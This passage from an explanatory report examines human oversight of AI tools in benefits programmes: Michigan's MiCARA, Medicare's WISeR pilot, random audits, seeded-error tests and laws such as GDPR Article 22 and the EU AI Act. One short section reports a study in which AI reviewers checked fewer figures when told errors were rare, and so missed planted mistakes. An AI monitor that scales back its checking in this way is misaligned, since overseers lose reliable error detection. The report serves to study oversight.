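The health department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that MiCARA had helped with 17,500 reads in three months, far more than a team could manage by hand. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 a read. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, which would be less than $9 each. Either figure is hard to interpret because the errors were only potential and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

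That missing figure matters for caseworkers as well as applicants. A caseworker can reasonably take each flag seriously if nine in 10 are right, but if only one in 10 is, she may ask nine households for documents they don't need to send, or start dismissing every flag without reading it. Knezek described the tool as finding the cases "most likely for fraud". Staff who see a flag as a sign of fraud may be less willing to believe a household that made an honest mistake.

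The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. Michele Gilman, the law professor who wrote about MiDAS, asked how well the state had tested it. The state answered that staff make every decision, which would be more convincing with figures on how many flags staff reject.

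A flag can also lead to a denial that costs the state nothing. Suppose MiCARA flags an unclear rent receipt, and the caseworker asks for a better one. If the family misses the letter and the caseworker closes the case, the family gets no food aid and the state avoids a possible payment error.

Other states are buying similar tools. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from SAS, one of the software companies that claimants sued over MiDAS. The system gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can review the most likely ones first. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no erroneous denials or delays. Both have an interest in the project, so an outside audit of denied cases would be better evidence.

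West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same system and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's AI system has a $4 million budget, and seven members of Congress, in a letter that Blake quotes, called it "new and relatively unproven technology". But even a doubtful tool may look like a reasonable purchase to a state's budget office when compared with a $150 million penalty.

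### A simulation of AI flags

In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood counted how many states could get below 6% with risk scores, AI flags or both, and estimated what the reviews would cost. In his design, an experienced reviewer checks some cases after the caseworker's decision but before the state pays. With both tools, the reviewer first checks the AI flags in the riskiest cases, then searches the cases without flags.

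Using risk scores alone to bring the payment error rate below 6% cost a median of about seven times as much as using AI flags and risk scores together, across the 25 states and districts where both approaches reached that target. The combined approach was cheaper in 22 of the 25. Even the more expensive reviews generally cost much less than the lowest penalty the state would otherwise face.

Chohlas-Wood simulated these results without having an AI tool read any cases. He took the errors that auditors had recorded, decided which kinds an AI tool might notice, and gave each error of those kinds an 80% chance of being flagged. He then added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were correct. The rest of the advantage comes from his assumptions about reviewers.

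| Assumption | Checking an AI flag | Checking one part of a high-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there | 80% | 50% |
| Where to look | The flag names the problem | The reviewer has to search |

With 100 flags, the reviewer spends 500 minutes, finds 80 real errors and corrects 64, or about eight minutes per correction. Suppose that, without flags, one in five of the parts she checks contains an error. She would then spend 1,000 minutes on 100 checks and correct 10 errors, or 100 minutes per correction. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the difference shows how much the result depends on knowing where to look.

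Flags would still save reviewer time even if they were much less accurate. If only 20 of the 100 flags were right, the reviewer would correct 16 errors in 500 minutes, or one every 31 minutes. Chohlas-Wood varied many assumptions, including review times and the share of errors that produce a flag, and the combined approach still cost less than risk scores alone in most places. In the test that varied detection, he kept the share of correct flags at 80%, and Michigan has not disclosed its share.

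The simulation's assumptions about false flags are also optimistic. Each false flag takes five minutes of the reviewer's time and does no other harm, because she always recognises that the case was correct. This sets *f*, the share of correct results that she wrongly changes, to zero in the formula for co-pilot review. The Los Angeles caseworkers often gave wrong answers after a wrong suggestion, so real reviewers might turn some correct cases into errors. False flags could also delay food aid while a family looks for another document.

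Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that he did not measure delays or extra paperwork, and that real tools may perform differently than he assumed. His costs also leave out building the software and correcting the errors reviewers find. The simulation is a good reason for states to run a trial that compares AI flags with independent audits and counts false flags, but it is much weaker evidence that MiCARA or Nevada's system already works.

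### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In SNAP, the state benefits financially when staff avoid payment errors. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing a system that lets private contractors earn money from denials. The six-year pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

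The government has grounds for concern about some of these services. Average spending on each skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients. Checking whether Medicare should pay for such treatments may therefore do some good, provided that the check identifies the unnecessary ones.

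A doctor can request prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, by sending the patient's records to a contractor. The contractor's software helps compare them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants contractors to approve requests automatically wherever possible. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. If she skips prior authorisation, the contractor reviews her claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

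On paper, this is the approve-only rule with a qualified reviewer. The weakness is how contractors are paid. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refusal on what the service usually costs Medicare in that region, adjusted for the contractor's accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts the contractor's share at up to 20% of the savings. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, gives 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

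Suppose the service costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 20%. The contractor earns $200 if it refuses the service and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. CMS can audit the contractor, reduce its payments or end its contract. But EFF, which sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records, found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A contractor with a low score would still earn at least $180 from the refusal.

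CMS does withhold or take back the contractor's payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, and the contractor must pay for each new review. This penalises wrongful refusals that somebody contests, but if the doctor gives up, the contractor keeps its payment. The safeguard therefore depends on persistence, as appeals do. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

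A clinician reviews refusals. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's argument that a human in the loop is probably not enough unless reviewers have the time to evaluate requests and the authority to override the AI. Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas, says it uses AI only to automate approvals, never to deny care. Yet officials there estimated that only 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

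If Cohere's account is right, clinicians denied the rest, so denials can be common even when humans make all of them. Some of those requests probably lacked documents or failed the rules, so the clinicians were not necessarily wrong. To learn whether the AI influenced them, CMS would need to compare their decisions with and without the AI's output.

### WISeR's first results

Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. Many answers missed the 72-hour target, and one request waited 83 days. CMS asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or corrective plans. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), CMS acted against Virtix over slow responses, so the action is not evidence that the company's AI misjudged requests.

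Patients faced delays even where a contractor planned to approve everything. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve all requests automatically until it was. Doctors in Ohio still complained in March about long waits, and some described patients in pain. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk waited three weeks to be refused a steroid injection and another four weeks to have it approved.

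The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared patients' health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the launch. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other services in the pilot by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which supports the view that the pilot caused the fall.

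The effect on injections weakened from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell only from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted, or the contractors may have fixed their early faults. Neprash and Barnett cannot say whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Use can also fall without a refusal. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection, then skipped another visit that his clinic wanted him to make for a form.

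CMS has since added an exemption from review for some doctors, due to start in Washington in July 2026. Providers qualify if they have made at least 10 requests and had 90% of them approved, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Sorting cases by the doctor's record could spare careful doctors a good deal of paperwork. But that record consists of the contractor's own decisions, and the contractor loses possible income whenever a doctor becomes exempt. A CMS planning document that EFF obtained also lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as services the pilot could cover in later years. A delay of a few weeks could do far more harm to patients waiting for these than to those waiting for a back injection.

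## Audits of the whole system: random samples, seeded errors and the power to stop

WISeR's clinicians, like caseworkers and appeal judges, look at one case at a time, which is a good way to find a misread pay slip but a poor way to find a bad rule. Suppose a software update makes an unemployment agency's rules engine ignore wages from a second employer, so that it wrongly denies one claimant in 200. A caseworker who handles 40 files a day meets such a denial about once a week. It looks right, because the file shows earnings below the limit and the notice cites the right law. If she notices the missing wages, she corrects that file and moves on, and 30 colleagues may each do the same, thinking the mistake is a one-off.

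Somebody has to compare many cases to see a pattern of errors, and that person needs the authority to change the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates the home care needed by people with cerebral palsy, much as Arkansas's algorithm did. They want senior staff to correct the tool itself so that front-line workers do not have to adjust each person's hours separately.

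### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop treating case-by-case review as their main protection against bad algorithms. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about risk-assessment tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

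He starts from the premise that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without reading it. Staff with real discretion often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

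Green explains this using the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green argues that requiring human review makes faulty tools look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line workers. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green adds that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop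 using it.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it in a high-stakes decision. It would have to show in a written report that the use crosses no agreed "red line", that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the plan relies on staff to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment that staff can do this, testing lay people first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

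Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide largely alone when a decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. He does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from every decision.

### Teams that do work

The main reply to Green is that some teams of people and algorithms have done well when evaluated. The child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have chosen better with a risk score than without one. Green himself cites an evaluation of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that it can help to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and he says that how far such improvements can go is an open empirical question.

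These examples show that his starting premise has exceptions, though he states it only as a finding about the "vast majority" of research. They weaken his proposal less. We know from a trial that the Colorado teams did well, but an agency that buys a different tool cannot assume that its own staff will do as well.

His standard is still hard to apply, because he asks for evidence both that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it. The Los Angeles caseworkers scored much higher with a chatbot, which would meet the first requirement, but they corrected only about a fifth of its wrong suggestions, which would fail the second. An agency that rejected the chatbot for that reason would leave clients with less accurate advice.

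Green's proposal could also slow down useful tools, the objection Martin and colleagues raise to blanket safeguards. Green would apply his process only when the stakes are high enough, but he does not say how high.

### Random audits and the number of cases they need

Testing done before launch goes out of date as claimants, rules and software change. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend a "human alongside the loop", an idea they take from a 2020 article by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho. The agency regularly sets aside a random sample of AI outputs, and staff check them for correctness and fairness. Because the sample is random, it includes claimants who never complained and decisions the software rated as high-confidence.

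A larger sample lets the agency rule out smaller error rates. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audited cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/*n* for samples of 100 or more. An agency that audits 500 cases and finds no errors can therefore rule out rates above about 0.6%, but a rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 wrong decisions per million.

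| Cases audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The number of audited cases matters much more than their share of the caseload, so a small state needs nearly as large a sample as a big one. If each audit takes four hours, 500 audits take about one employee's working year, and 3,000 take six. These sample sizes assume that auditors catch every error. If they miss one in five, a clean sample of 500 is consistent with an error rate of about 0.75%.

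An agency can learn more from the same number of audits by choosing which decisions to sample. Suppose it makes a million decisions, of which 200,000 are denials, and a faulty rule causes 1,000 of those denials. A random sample of 500 decisions has a 39% chance of including at least one of the faulty denials, while a random sample of 500 denials has a 92% chance. Auditors who find one should trace its cause and search for every other file the same rule affected, since they could easily mistake a single error in 500 for an isolated one.

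Audits are worse at detecting small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% after a software update, an agency would need to audit about 8,000 cases from before the update and 8,000 from after it.

The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, so a family may already have gone without food by the time an auditor opens its file. People outside the sample get no individual protection, and the sample may miss errors that mostly affect a small group. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks on risky or low-confidence cases. An agency that adds these extra checks has to keep them apart from the random sample or reweight the results. Otherwise, the overall error rate will look too high.

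### Seeded errors

A random audit estimates the share of decisions that are wrong, but it does not directly show how well reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. An agency can measure that by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases.

Airports already test screeners with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. A benefits agency could insert fictional claims in which the AI recommends the wrong result. If caseworkers correct 30 of 100 such claims, their catch rate, *d* in the co-pilot formula, is about 30%, and probably between 20% and 40%.

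Auditors can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors staff missed. If the same caseworkers corrected 150 real errors that month, the tool probably made about 500 (150 divided by 0.3), and about 350 became decisions. The estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If staff catch only 10% of real errors, the tool made about 1,500, and staff missed about 1,350.

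Research on software that checks scientific papers shows how hard it is to meet that condition. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured a checker's catch rate on 90 mistakes that the researchers inserted, so the figure leaves out any mistakes already in the papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors drawn from a list of 62 types, though even a list that long covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Some of the errors were made by deleting a sentence that readers needed. Agencies could copy that method, for instance by removing a packer's screenshot from the documents that an AI tool shows, since a missing document is harder to notice than a wrong number.

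The same benchmark does not count false alarms. In benefits, a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every seeded error but would also turn correct approvals into wrongful denials. The agency therefore has to check a sample of the recommendations that staff changed.

Seeding can also alter the behaviour it measures. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. They looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when the researchers told them that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%. Reviewers fixed the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so they missed errors because they checked too little. People may behave differently, but caseworkers who know that one file in 20 is a test will probably read more carefully. That helps claimants, but the catch rate may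 fall if the tests stop.

Seeded errors are a better test of a new screen than asking staff whether they like it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking AI agents' work found errors faster and were more confident with a redesigned display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Override records and sudden changes

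Agencies can also learn from records of when staff change an AI recommendation, if they break these down by claim type and by caseworker. Suppose caseworkers change 3% of recommendations overall, but 15% of those involving a second employer. The difference suggests a rule about second employers is wrong and shows the agency which files to audit. Green suggests checking these records for racial disparities too.

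Records for individual workers need more caution. If caseworkers normally change 3% of files, one who reviews 40 in a day has about a 30% chance of changing none, so a day without changes shows little. Her chance of changing none of 200 files in a week is about 0.2%. That is a good reason to look at her work, though she may handle easier claims. If managers use the numbers to punish staff, staff will learn to produce a normal-looking rate, and the records will be useless for finding faults.

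A change in a figure can be as informative as its level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to investigate if the override rate suddenly drops, and to have a dashboard that shows, for example, a surge in notices about one issue. The same approach would work for enrolment. If a programme normally closes 8,000 cases a month for missing paperwork, and closes 12,000 in the month after a software update, somebody should examine those closures before the next batch goes out. An agency that updates one region at a time can compare it with regions still on the old version, which helps to distinguish a software fault from the effects of a new law or a seasonal rise in work.

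Such alarms miss small and long-standing faults. A rule that wrongly closes 1,000 cases over a year adds about 83 a month, which would not stand out from the normal variation around 8,000. A fault present since launch causes no sudden change.

### Who can stop the system

Finding a fault helps claimants only if someone acts on it. Michigan took 22 months to switch off automatic fraud findings, and Australia kept averaging incomes for 32 months after a tribunal member first rejected the method.

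Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as including the actual power to suspend or end a system's use, and they want agencies to be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people. They do not assign that power to a particular post. Agencies have good reason to name one official, because a committee can postpone a decision and each department can assume that another will act. The official would need to see the audit results directly and should not be responsible for the savings that justified the software. Written rules would also help, such as one that suspends automatic denials if an audit finds that more than 2% are wrong.

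Suspending the whole system can also hurt people, because claims would pile up while staff took over the work. The official should therefore have the option to stop only part of it, for instance by halting denials and repayment demands while approvals continue. The agency would also have to keep enough trained caseworkers to handle the returned cases, which reduces the savings from automation.

The official may still depend on auditors who have reasons to please the agency. The EDPS calls for regular external audits and describes researcher Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight. Under that proposal, auditors would serve limited terms or rotate so that they do not come to share the institution's interests, and people could challenge the system in court.

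### What SNAP and unemployment audits check

American benefits programmes already run large random audits, which an agency could adapt to check its AI. In SNAP, as Chohlas-Wood describes, each state draws a random sample of recipient households every month. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find a job that the file does not mention. They also record where each error arose and why, such as a caseworker entering wages incorrectly. If states also recorded which software had handled each case, auditors could use the same sample to check whether one tool was producing more errors than others.

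In fiscal 2024 the payment error rate counted a payment as wrong only if it differed from the correct amount by more than $56. A faulty rule that underpaid 100,000 households by $40 a month would cost them $48 million a year without raising the rate, although auditors would see the shortfall in individual files.

That sample excludes people whom a state has turned away, and only the case and procedural error rate covers them. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists this rate, payment accuracy and timeliness as the three areas on which USDA evaluates states. USDA put the national rate at 23% in fiscal 2016, and it rose to almost 44% in 2024. The rate also counts faulty letters, so the rise does not show how many more eligible people states refused.

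Unemployment insurance audits cover denials as well as payments, but small state samples limit their precision. If California's 134 audited denials from 2023 were a simple random sample, the true share of improper denials could have been from about 19% to 33%. A state would struggle to tell from such a sample whether a new AI tool had made denials better or worse.

Neither programme's audits can count people who never receive a decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that she earns too much for SNAP and she does not apply, there is no file to sample. If a fraud flag freezes a laid-off packer's claim, the claim is recorded as neither a payment nor a denial. An agency would have to follow up a random sample of abandoned applications, frozen claims and chatbot conversations to find these people.

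### The 2025 recommendations and their evidence

The fullest advice specifically for benefits agencies is Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's 2025 report, which groups its recommendations under five headings: involving the people a system affects, creating the right conditions for oversight, funding it, building tools for it, and training staff.

Many of the recommendations concern power outside the agency. Under them, agencies should pay recipients for taking part in oversight and not count the money against their benefits. A body that recipients can join should have formal powers, at least to get information from the agency and its contractors. The recommendations also include a warning that a standard 30-day comment period may be too short for the public to assess a system that took years to build. The agency should also publish a plain-language list of its AI systems, with their known faults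 and performance for different groups.

Inside the agency, caseworkers would see both the original documents and the AI's reading of them, and their goals would not reward speed. The agency would add staff as the number of AI decisions grew. The report concedes that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency gains agencies hope for.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that there is a "dearth of research and guidance" on what human oversight should look like in practice, and that existing studies do not establish which techniques suit benefits work. Their advice draws on other scholarship, a workshop with recipients, officials and experts, and experience of fighting harmful systems. Some of their recommendations have experimental support, such as letting staff judge a case before they see the AI's answer. They offer no trials of recipient bodies or dashboards in a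 benefits agency. They also cite Green to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, although he argues that it generally does not.

The report also suggests that an agency should consider presuming that applicants qualify whenever it cannot oversee the system quickly enough and determinations are running late. The agency, rather than the claimant, would then bear the consequences of short staffing. Some ineligible people would be paid, and the report does not estimate how many or say whether they would have to repay the money.

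## What the law requires of human review

The law does not require agencies to do most of what Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend, and the binding rules differ on when a person must be involved. Some require human review only if a claimant asks for it after the decision. Others require that staff make the decision, that unusual cases go to an official, or only that someone be able to supervise the software.

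### A person on request: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of unemployment pay does. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Benefits agencies will usually rely on the last of these, because someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

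When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision. It requires only "suitable" safeguards when a law authorises the decision, so a welfare claimant's protection depends on what her country's parliament enacts.

Much depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities closed the loophole Green describes, in which someone approves each decision without reading it. Under the guidelines, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't require that the reviewer have enough time, which a caseworker with 40 files to finish is likely to lack.

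The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could be left without an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

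A fraud score or a recommendation to deny could therefore count as the decision even when a caseworker signs the letter. The court did not put a number on "strongly", so national judges have to look at what staff actually do. Clerks changed the results of Poland's profiling tool less than 1% of the time, so those results could well have counted as decisions. Arguing that the clerks agreed because the tool was right would not have helped the job centres, since the test is how much the decision depends on the score.

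That same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the jobseeker algorithm that Green criticises. A lower court had accepted that counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established how far the counsellors' decisions depended on the algorithm, which cannot be settled by calling a score a "second opinion".

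Courts have also examined whether a human check was real, though the clearest example comes from outside benefits. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in Uber's decisions to block drivers it suspected of fraud was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees involved knew about the matter.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal gives up a general ban to make automated decisions easier, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar criticism. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that member states agreed their negotiating position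 on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament start once it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

### The UK and Finland

The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant decisions by software alone on most lawful grounds. They have to tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, get a human to intervene, and contest it. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which PIP decisions depend on but many Universal Credit decisions do not. Parliament can still authorise automation of decisions that use such data in the public interest. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer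 to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase, but organisations must consider how far a decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify what counts, with Parliament's approval. They could require reviewers to read the evidence, or let a quick glance at a recommendation count. This matters for DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, because applicants are entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions if the staff who check the model's flags have no real influence on the outcome.

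Finland ties automation more tightly to later review. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority was issuing automated decisions without a proper legal basis. The Administrative Procedure Act has provided that basis since May 2023. An agency may automate a decision only if it has determined in advance that such cases need no individual judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that need it. The software must apply rules that people have drawn up from the law.

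If the packer had claimed in Finland, software could apply an earnings test, but it could not decide whether she quit unless an official had first weighed the two accounts. A language model that weighed them itself would not be following rules drawn up in advance. The claimant must also be able to ask the agency to reconsider, with an official handling the request, unless the agency has granted everything she asked for.

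Finland combines sorting by claim type with appeals-based review. Sorting limits the damage that bad software judgements can do, but the review still depends on people objecting.

### A person has to decide: SNAP and Canada

US food aid law goes further than Finland's. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, states must use public employees hired under a merit system to certify households, and the regulations reserve the interview and the certification for them. This requirement is much older than the current AI tools and concerns who employs the staff, but it is also an obstacle to having software decide a SNAP application entirely. USDA guidance from 2024 lets states automate routine steps while merit staff make the eligibility decision. So when Michigan says that staff make every decision about cases MiCARA reads, it is also saying that it follows federal law.

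The rule allows co-pilot review and adds the right to a hearing. It sets no standard for how carefully the employee reviews the case, so one who accepts a recommendation in 10 seconds has still certified the household. Federal auditors check whether the payment or denial was correct, but not whether the employee's review made any difference. Michigan's ban on fraud findings based only on a discrepancy flagged by a computer is stricter in one respect, because the version the House passed required the agency to examine the facts independently.

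Federal advice on AI in state-run benefits was once more detailed. A plan from the US health department (HHS, 2024) sorted uses of AI in the programmes the department funds, such as Medicaid, into three tiers of risk. The top tier included tools that recommend an eligibility decision to a caseworker, as well as tools that make the decision themselves. The middle tier included chatbots that answer staff questions, since they could become risky if they led to wrong information or worse outcomes for claimants. The bottom tier included summaries of case files, because staff would use them as a starting point and then read the details.

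HHS also said that an agency can cause automation bias by setting a pace that prevents meaningful review or by penalising employees who question a system. This is the closest federal benefits policy has come to defining inadequate review. The executive order behind the plan had also called for regular evaluation to detect unjust denials.

But states never had to follow the plan, and the executive order and memo behind it are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that April the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the memo on federal AI use that HHS had aligned its tiers with. Both changes came before most states began looking for software to avoid the new SNAP penalties.

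Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, including those that handle Employment Insurance, but not the provinces, which run social assistance. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, where the effects are mostly reversible and brief, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

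A department scores a project by adding up points for its risks and expressing the total as a percentage of the maximum. A score up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If the department has taken at least 80% of the possible precautions, it may deduct 15% from the score. A system that scores 55% is at Level III, but the deduction moves it to Level II, where no person has to make the decision.

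Rewarding precautions makes some sense, but it allows paperwork and consultation to replace a human decision. The answers also involve judgement. An official could call a wrongful denial reversible because the agency can pay the arrears later, although the claimant may have lost her home by then. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least criticise the answers. The directive requires a human decision at the higher levels but sets no standard for how independent of the software that decision must be.

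### Unusual cases go to an official: Germany's section 31a

German social law is the clearest legal example of automation with escalation. Since 2017, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic process would not have picked up.

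The second sentence deals with facts missing from the data, the hardest cases for any sorting rule. If the packer wrote on her form that her supervisor had sent her home, the authority would have to consider that, even though the program reads only the employer's code for why she left. German tax law gives taxpayers a designated field on the return for such facts, and an entry there is a reason for an official to look at the return. Section 31a does not require such a field. It also does not specify that a person must consider the packer's facts, which leaves open whether having a language model read her note would be enough.

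Section 31a is also looser than Germany's general law on administrative procedure, which permits full automation only where a specific provision allows it and the official has no discretion. Section 31a has neither limit. The authority decides what counts as a reason to involve an official, and the section does not require it to check a sample of the cases decided without one. An authority could therefore comply on paper while setting the threshold for involving an official so high that hardly any cases reached one.

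### Someone has to be able to oversee the system: the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

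This is the most detailed description of a reviewer in any of these laws, but it does not require a person to decide benefits cases. Software may decide alone if somebody can supervise it and intervene. The Act does require at least two people to confirm a result in one area, remote biometric identification, so legislators were willing to require human checks when they thought the stakes were high enough. The Act also does not require agencies to measure how often their reviewers catch errors.

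The EU AI Act probably does not cover some harmful software. It applies to systems that infer their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. If Robodebt had operated in the EU, its averaging would most likely have fallen outside the Act, but it would have come under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to any automated processing.

None of these duties applies to benefits systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

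The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* finds that the obligations have not changed, apart from the dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), however, the 2026 regulation softened the general duty to train staff, so employers must now support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The separate requirement that overseers be competent still applies.

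### Which tools count as high-risk

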